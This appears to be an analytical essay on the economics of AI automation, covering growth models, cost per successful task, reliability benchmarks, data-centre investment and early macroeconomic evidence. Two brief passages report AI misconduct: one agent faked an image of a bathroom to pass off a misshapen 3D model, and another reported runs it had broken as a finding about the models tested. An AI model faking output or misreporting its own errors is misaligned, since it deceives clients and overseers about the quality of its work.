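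Weak links also exist inside firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million records of software work from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' output and employment did not change to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. This weak link may disappear if AI learns to review code too, but so far it has kept firms from getting the full benefit of faster programming.

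### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. A graduate today, for example, is probably not much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

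They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. At that rate, a machine that was only just worth buying would be about twice as good a bargain as a worker after 20 years. Productivity growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

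The baseline covers improvements made by people and everything else unrelated to automation. For private business, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year, so practically all of the growth came from the second term.

Jones and Tonetti next imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, though machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been close to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 per cent. At least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since 1950 would have been lost. Better machines were valuable mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later productivity growth in retailing, carmaking and software, but only about 20 per cent in the computer industry.

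To do this calculation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines were doing in each decade, and no official statistics record that. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at various dates. On average, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

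Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The lost share of growth remains large when σ changes. It is still at least 57 per cent if σ is 0.1, and it is 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. But if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, they can show only that machines improved 0.1 points a year faster than people, and freezing automation might have had almost no effect on growth. The 87 per cent therefore depends on how well a language model can reconstruct economic history, which nobody has checked independently.

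### Growth if the past continues

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between automation and invention. They run the model with two speeds of progress. In the first, machines throughout the economy continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth speeds up, but only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth.

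The second version assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Under this assumption, economic growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These dates are easy to misread because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, about double the actual US rate. The length of the wait, about 40 years, is more useful. Automating away the weak links would take that long even if the whole economy started to behave like the computer industry. If it started to do so in 2027, the explosion would come in the late 2060s.

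Whether growth ever explodes turns on a narrower margin than the two forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's main case, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is above one:

(0.5 + 1.43 × percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year) / 3

The 0.5 is the yearly percentage by which people improve, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output, including population growth. The threshold is 1.75 per cent of remaining tasks a year. ChatGPT's figure for private business is 1.7 per cent, so a very small error could mean that the historical rate was above the threshold. This would make little difference to anyone alive now, because growth near the threshold accelerates so slowly that the next few decades look much the same either way.

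Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a while and then falls back towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Economists call this slowdown Baumol's cost disease. As everything else gets cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to work in which productivity hardly rises. Jones and Tonetti mention some tasks likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused elderly patient with dementia at night. In the version based on private business, though, nobody could tell the explosion and the slowdown apart for the next 75 years.

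### Five conditions for double-digit growth

One can be sceptical of rapid growth without trusting any single model. Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion from harmless-looking numbers. Their objection is that such models quietly assume five things, and that all five would have to be true for growth to exceed 10 per cent a year in the next 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
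2. People keep spending a lot on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side. GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output of each good, weighted by what people spend on it. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent. If automated goods take half of all spending, GDP grows by 16 per cent. If they become so cheap that they take only a tenth, GDP grows by 4.8 per cent, even though AI is improving as fast as before. The rest of the spending might go to jobs too messy to automate, scarce physical goods such as land, or services that people want from another person.

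The third condition matters because AI workers, unlike human ones, do not buy goods and services. If wages fall as a share of income, the people who own the machines must spend or invest the difference. Fast growth in Korinek and Suh's model also depends on this spending or investment.

Some of the five conditions are less strict than Moll and Imas suggest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth passes 30 per cent with no improvement in technology if AI workers are cheap enough, so explosive progress in research would help but may not be essential. Cyber incidents would have to be large and increasingly frequent to hold growth down. Cutting growth from 12 to 10 per cent for a year would take losses of about 2 per cent of output, and losses would have to keep rising to hold it there. However, an attack on one essential task could do more damage than that task's share of GDP suggests. The first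 two conditions are much harder to do without, and they are enough to make double-digit growth look unlikely soon.

Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a more reasonable baseline, though they say the uncertainty is enormous and they are not making a forecast. They have also bet money that American growth will stay below a very high limit until 2033. Their baseline is still far above what Jones and Tonetti get by continuing past trends. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry expect even faster growth because they extrapolate from what they see around them. A programmer whose work has changed completely in two years may forget how much of the economy consists of restaurants, hospitals and building sites.

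### Competence and coordination

Gains could also arrive slowly because AI agents may be good at tasks long before they are good at working together. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that AI's economic effects depend on two thresholds, one for competence and one for coordination. Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind.

Competence means skill at tasks such as coding and writing. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which develops a model with the same two capabilities, measures a firm's competence by averaging its members' scores for each skill and then taking the harmonic mean of those averages. Under a harmonic mean, a low score in one skill limits how much a high score in the other can help. An AI agent that scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8. Raising its coding score to 100 increases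 its competence only to 2.0, but raising its writing score from 1 to 2 increases it to 3.3.

An AI agent with uneven skills can be more useful when paired with a person. Suppose the agent scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while the person scores 1 for coding and 9 for writing. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but together they average 5 for both skills, so the team's competence is 5. If the agent later scores 9 for writing as well, a firm of its copies has a competence of 9, and adding the person would lower it. The person might still find a job, but only at a wage low enough to offset the loss in competence.

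Coordination determines how productivity changes as a firm adds workers. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms stop growing when organising one more activity internally costs as much as paying an outsider to do it. Suppose meetings, misunderstandings and office politics reduce each worker's output by 5 per cent every time a firm doubles in size. A firm of 1,024 people has doubled ten times from a single worker, so each member produces only 60 per cent as much as they would alone. The firm needs some other advantage to survive against small competitors. If AI agents could coordinate without such losses, this limit on firm size would disappear, and companies could expand by running more copies of them.

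According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Imas and colleagues expect gains in competence to gradually change wages, prices and the division of work between people and AI, while leaving the structure of industries largely unchanged. Crossing the coordination threshold could abruptly change employment, wages and market concentration. In a summary of the work, Imas adds that AI will probably affect wages before employment or market structure. He also recommends tracking coordination more closely, because most benchmarks still don't measure it.

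This kind of delay differs from the one in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth picks up so gradually that people might hardly notice. If coordination is the obstacle, the economy could look almost unchanged for years while agents improve, and then change quickly, so slow growth today would be poor evidence that growth will stay slow.

Some reports from companies fit the idea that coordination is holding AI back. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) says executives keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive with AI. Their companies have not boomed, and the small teams have caused infighting by doing work that used to belong to the legal, marketing or sales departments. He calls AI a "single-player technology" because a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as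 an organisation. His evidence comes from conversations, and executives may exaggerate what their best teams have done. The problem he describes is also partly about coordination between people, which better AI agents might bypass but would not necessarily solve.

### How quickly the weak links could give way

The weak-link formula limits the size of the gains from a given amount of automation, but not how fast they arrive. If unlimited cognitive work raised output by 48 per cent within four years, growth would average about 10 per cent a year over that period. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes the same point about automation that takes less than ten years. Jones and Tonetti find slow growth because they assume that automation proceeds at its past pace.

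The past may be a poor guide to this pace. The machines that firms bought between 1950 and 2023 each did a few tasks, and automating the next task meant inventing another machine. A general AI system could learn many tasks at once, so automation might jump instead of rising steadily. Jones and Tonetti try to allow for this in their second version, which is modelled on the computer industry, but even that may be too slow. By the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so a dollar buys roughly 32 per cent more of it each year. An AI worker whose main cost was computing would gain on human workers more than three times as fast as machines do in that version. But the version's 9.5-point lead applies to every machine in the economy, including cranes and delivery vans, and nothing suggests that all of those will improve by 32 per cent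 a year.

Potlogea and Ho think economists have overrated bottlenecks of this kind. They argue that explosive growth would come mainly from adding AI workers, but they recommend only moderate confidence in either direction. Adding workers also does not remove a bottleneck if the new workers cannot do the task in question, so ten million more AI programmers would not relieve a shortage of plumbers.

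Firms can also reorganise so that a weak link matters less. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out a "chain" of neighbouring steps without stopping. For example, a monthly sales report might require someone to collect figures, clean them, interpret them, draft the text and format it. If AI can do everything except interpret the figures, a person has to check what the AI has done so far, interpret the figures and hand the work back. Once AI becomes good enough at interpretation, it can do all five steps and the person only has to check the finished report.

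The firm then saves the cost of the handover as well as the cost of the step. The firm may therefore gain by giving AI a step that people still do better, contrary to the usual rule that each worker should do what they are comparatively best at. For the same reason, productivity can jump when AI becomes able to do the one step that was breaking the chain, even if its earlier improvements on other steps achieved little. This supports the critics to some extent, since a long period of disappointing results could end suddenly. But redesigning jobs takes time, and Chen and Stratton's software firms, which are among the easiest places to use AI, are still held back by code review.

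The most ambitious reply is that general AI could remove all the remaining weak links at once. Growth would then explode even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, because the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do is what limits it. Whether AI could remove them all depends on what "general" means. AI that could do all cognitive work would still leave about a third of GDP going to human work that cannot be done from a computer, such as wiring buildings and caring for patients. Removing those weak links too would take robots as capable and as cheap as the people they replace, and customers who are happy to have robots look after their children.

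## Whether AI can do the work reliably and at a lower cost than people

A firm automates a task when a finished, acceptable result costs less from a machine than from a person. The relevant price is therefore the price of a success, which includes the failed attempts and the time someone spends finding out which attempts failed:

cost per success = (cost of running an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

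Suppose a skilled person charges $200 for a market report. An AI agent's attempt costs $40 to run, and paying an editor to check it costs another $30. If half the attempts succeed, the firm needs an average of two for each acceptable report and pays $140. If a quarter succeed, it needs four and pays $280. The agent is cheaper than the person only if more than 35 per cent of its attempts succeed, so an improvement from 30 to 40 per cent would lead the firm to replace the person, but one from 5 to 15 per cent would not.

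Cheaper computing reduces only part of the cost. If the cost of running an attempt fell from $40 to $4, each success would cost $136 at a 25 per cent success rate, and $120 of that would pay for checking.

The formula holds only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but some agents fail at the same tasks every time. A firm using such an agent has to hire the person after one failed attempt. At a 50 per cent success rate, it pays an average of $70 + 0.5 × $200, or $170, so it saves half as much as it would if retrying worked.

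The formula also holds only if the editor catches every bad report. At a 50 per cent success rate, there is one bad report for every good one. If the editor misses one bad report in 20, and each missed report costs the firm $2,000, that adds an average of $100 to the cost of each good report and makes the agent more expensive than the person. People make expensive mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of theirs to the $200.

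### Errors over long jobs

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a job with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 = 0.37). At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure rises to 90 per cent.

The effect on cost is even larger. Suppose the market report takes 100 steps, and an attempt still costs $70 to run and check. If the agent is 99 per cent reliable at each step, a success costs $191, slightly less than the person's fee. For a report twice as long, each attempt costs $140 and the person charges $400. But the agent succeeds only 13 per cent of the time, so a success costs $1,045. If the editor checks the first half before the agent starts the second, the cost falls to $382. A firm with an unreliable agent therefore does better to break long jobs into short ones and pay someone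 to check each piece.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that corrects nine in ten of its errors raises its reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Many errors also do no harm. How much errors compound in practice therefore has to be measured.

### Consistency on easy questions

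*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants and asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

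The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. The last column below gives the score each model would have had if its errors had been spread at random.

| Model | Single try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
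| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on the usual single-try score but by 29 points when every attempt has to succeed, so a buyer who compared only single-try scores would miss most of the difference in reliability.

Every model's mistakes cluster on particular questions, so the models are more consistent than they would be if their errors were random. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Retrying can fix only the errors on questions the model sometimes gets right, and only if somebody can recognise the right answer. The consistent failures are also hard to plan around, because a model that fails one question in a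 family of four usually gets the other three right.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning did little to reduce them. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low lowered its 16-out-of-16 score from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones. A firm can therefore make a model more reliable by paying for more computing when the work consists of text and numbers, but this helps much less with visual work.

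The models would probably have done better on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers got 90.8 per cent right on the original question from each family, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked the volunteers the same question repeatedly, so it is unclear how people would do on the stricter measure.

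### Paid work from start to finish

The most direct test of whether AI can replace paid workers is to give it jobs that clients have already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI do this with freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and web apps. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. That is an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

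When the test came out, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models', but the judges still considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

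The Center also published the most that each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough estimate of the cost per success:

| Agent | Projects passed | Spending limit per project | Limit divided by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

A client who gave every project to one of these agents might therefore have paid at least as much per success as a professional charges, even before checking the work. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but was not obviously cheaper per success. The true costs are lower than these figures because many attempts did not reach the limit. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited an agent would pay far less per success.

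Checking work like this is expensive. Paying a professional $50 for an hour of checking would double the Opus 4.8 figure to $1,200. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge had to open the model in the right software to notice this, which AI judges do unreliably. Checking may therefore remain expensive for some time after AI makes the work itself cheaper.

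Epoch AI tried a similar test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI output by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that the newest models also fell short of the standard.

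An AI agent can have a high average score and still finish few jobs, because a finished job has to meet all its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90 per cent of the time, it meets all ten only 35 per cent of the time. In a December test by the sales-software company Rox, most of the leading models scored 85 to 91 per cent on average but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026).

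Results are better in some office work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 per cent on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor designed this test and sells experts' help with training AI. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of the test, along with the freelance test, and concluded that high scores would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A consultant, for example, also has to find out what the client wants.

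The same evidence suggests that automation might spread as agents meet more of each task's requirements. An agent that meets 65 per cent of them may save an employee some time, and one that meets them all can take over the task. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it in daily work.

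### Running costs as tasks get longer

The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling every few months. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this trend doesn't account for the cost of the work. If a new model can do a job three times as long but costs nine times as much to use, each hour of human work it replaces has become three times as expensive. Such progress would be of little use to employers, even though it would impress researchers.

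In METR's public data on software tasks, the computing for a successful attempt near the limit of each model's ability has cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would charge, with no upward trend as the tasks got longer. That figure probably understates AI's cost, because models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks, and it excludes the cost of checking the work. Even so, it suggests that computing is not the main cost. If an agent's attempt at the $200 market report cost $6 to run and $30 to check, the agent would break even at a success rate of 18 per cent.

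Some long tasks cost a lot to run with AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. That would pay an engineer earning $80 an hour for about four working days, and Epoch estimates that the hardest programs in the test would take an engineer weeks or months. Even if only one attempt in four succeeded, each success would cost $10,400 on average, or about 130 hours of the engineer's pay. Rebuilding a program also suits AI because the original shows exactly how the copy should behave, which makes the copy easy to check.

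Outside software, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the freelance projects, agents were no less likely to succeed when the work had taken a professional longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. If errors compounded at a constant rate, the agents should have done much worse on the longer projects. They seem to fail on these projects mainly because they lack some skills altogether, and retrying doesn't help with that.

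Newer models also need less time for the same work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The time per successful task therefore fell from 114 minutes to 55. But the best model is often too expensive for the task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Employers may therefore have to wait for a cheaper model before automating much ordinary office work.

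### The cost of building the systems

All of these comparisons use the prices that developers charge. If those prices are too low to cover the developers' costs, AI looks cheaper than it is, and its cost advantage could disappear when investors stop paying the difference.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its prices are not far below its costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Prices about 3 per cent higher would have covered it, if customers had bought as much. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

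Spending on computing is the largest risk in these accounts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly, but its quarterly growth has already slowed from 144 to 47 per cent.

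Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026). More capacity should lower the price of an attempt, unless demand grows even faster.

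Much of the cost falls on the companies that own the data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
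| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of the spending is outside the United States. Still, investment in telecommunications peaked at only about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. If these companies rent out computing at prices too low to recover their investment, AI developers' accounts understate what AI costs.

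The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. The asset manager Research Affiliates calculates that if chips stay economically useful for two years, more than four-fifths of the spending replaces old equipment without adding capacity. If they stay useful for seven years, the share is still over two-fifths. The companies therefore have to keep spending to maintain their capacity, unlike the owner of a railway, who might build once and collect profits for decades.

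### How much productivity would justify the investment

Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' spending how productive those companies must expect the AI sector to become. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Companies invest until one more dollar of equipment would only just pay for itself. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to the sector's productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high. Investment has to rise by a larger factor during the build-up because companies are adding equipment as well as replacing it.

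They find that the spending expected by 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. This jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If further jumps of the same size follow, the total could reach 58 points, and AI could make up 39 per cent of the economy. Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. If he is right, these companies are spending far too much.

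The calculation is good evidence of what the companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense, but weak evidence that they are right. Managers may be copying one another, or spending because falling behind a rival seems worse than wasting money. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that the companies risk bankruptcy if the investment fails.

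### Investors' profits and society's gains

Investors could lose money on AI even if it made society much richer. The market report in the earlier example costs $140 from an agent and $200 from a person. A supplier without competitors could charge $195 and keep nearly all the savings. If ten suppliers offered equally good agents, competition would push the price towards $140, so customers would save almost $60 a report and suppliers would barely cover their costs. If the suppliers had built too many data centres, the price could fall further, which would help customers but hurt shareholders.

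Similarly, many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s went bankrupt, but other companies bought the cables cheaply and the public got faster internet connections. AI chips are less likely to bring such lasting benefits because they lose their value sooner, though buildings, power supplies and knowledge of how to train models would last longer.

AI could also be profitable while doing little for society. If a person charged $200 for the report and an agent could produce it for $190, the agent's supplier could undercut the person and still make a profit, but the economy would save only $10. The person would lose the fee and might have to take worse-paid work. A large share of spending could go to AI in this way without making the country much richer.

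Data centres also use electricity and the labour of construction workers and engineers that could have gone to other projects, a loss to society that investors don't bear. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, reports some evidence that AI spending is crowding out other activity. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, those resources would already have been used, whoever ended up owning the buildings. Bankruptcies among AI companies would be weak evidence about whether AGI is useful, but they could delay its development, because developers rely on investors' money to train new models.

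## What the economy shows so far

A boom in data centre construction is weak evidence that general AI matters to the wider economy, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone gets more done with them. Higher productivity among the people who use AI would be much better evidence.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, reviewed the effects of building and using AI. They published it in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, before several of this year's strongest models came out. They found that investment had surged and was pushing up some prices, that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the effects on jobs and productivity were small so far. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

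### What building AI has added to output

Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, compared with almost $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the Fed paper. Based on projects announced by May 2026, Carollo and colleagues expect annual spending to pass $880 billion, or more than 2 per cent of GDP, by the end of 2027. These plans could be delayed because the wait for some gas turbines that power data centres has grown from two years to more than five.

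Much of this spending adds nothing to American GDP, because GDP includes investment but subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million and GDP stays the same. The Richmond Fed reported that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. A figure like that greatly exaggerates AI's contribution unless it excludes imported equipment.

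In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how spending on data centres and their equipment affects GDP. He calculates that by the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP spent on domestic production. The model's estimate of the total effect is also about 0.3 per cent, so the knock-on effects must roughly cancel out. For example, construction workers spend their wages, but stronger demand also raises interest rates, which discourages house building.

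The estimate of domestic spending depends heavily on the import share. Carollo and colleagues think about half of data-centre spending goes abroad. If that were true of the spending Furman counts, the domestic part would be 0.65 per cent of GDP, twice what it would be with a 75 per cent import share. Based on the trade data, Furman thinks the import share is even higher than 75 per cent.

Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction has. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that the boom, including this extra spending, has raised GDP by 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. About half of the extra output therefore depends on investors' beliefs about AI's future profits. If the construction boom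 ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, according to the model.

Investment also adds to *growth* only while it is rising. Morgan Stanley, a bank, expects capital spending by the large cloud companies and their newer competitors to rise by 75 per cent, from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, and then by 7 per cent, to $1.77 trillion in 2028. The boost to growth would therefore mostly be over by 2028, even though spending would be at a record.

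Some forecasts are much higher. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that finishing the data centres now planned would cost an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, this would exceed the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. But in 2026, for the first time, five of the largest investors are on course to spend more than their operations bring in, so finishing the data centres depends on lenders and outside investors.

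So far the construction boom has raised prices. In the year to March 2026, American consumer prices for a category that includes computers, video and audio equipment and software rose by nearly 8 per cent, after falling by about 3 per cent a year for the previous three years. 金融界 reports that memory chips and data storage also became more expensive, and that some software companies may be passing on the cost of new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that these increases raised overall inflation slightly. CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, the bank's president, also blamed AI investment for part of the country's inflation in November. If AI made firms much more productive, it should eventually lower their costs and prices, but the Fed economists cannot yet see this in the data.

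### How many people use AI, and how much

Surveys from early 2026 found that more than 40 per cent of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10 per cent use it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026) also describes workplace use as widespread but shallow. Outside work, about half of adults used AI in 2025, mainly to find information and to write.

Estimates for firms vary much more. About 20 per cent use AI according to the Census Bureau's regular business survey, while other studies put the figure between 58 and 78 per cent. Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded and how researchers weight the answers. In an economy with one firm of 910 people that uses AI and nine firms of ten people that do not, only 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of workers are in a firm that does. Large firms do use AI more than small ones, so surveys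 that give them more weight produce higher figures.

Firms that use AI usually confine it to a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance. It is still fairly uncommon in research and development, where it might do the most for long-run growth.

With use this limited, even a helpful tool would have a small effect on total output. If the 10 per cent of workers who use AI daily each saved one hour in eight, the whole workforce would save 1.25 per cent of its hours. That is less than 0.4 percentage points a year over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and the Fed's analysis. Occasional users would add something, but an hour a day is a generous assumption for daily users. An effect of this size would be hard to see because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for other reasons.

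### Why faster productivity growth may not be AI's doing

American productivity has been growing quickly. Output per hour rose by 2.9 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), compared with an average of 1.6 per cent since 2007. St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly credit AI when they talk to investors, but managers have an obvious reason to say that their AI spending is working.

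The timing fits this explanation poorly. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the increase began before generative AI had spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that productivity has been well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. A small group of industries accounts for most of the gain. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but the difference explains little of the national increase.

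The construction boom can explain only a small part of the increase in productivity growth, although GSFM, a fund manager, suspects that it is responsible because data centres add to output while employing few people. Productivity growth is 1.3 percentage points above its average since 2007. If building AI has raised GDP by 0.3 per cent since mid-2024, as Furman estimates, it has added about 0.15 points a year to GDP growth.

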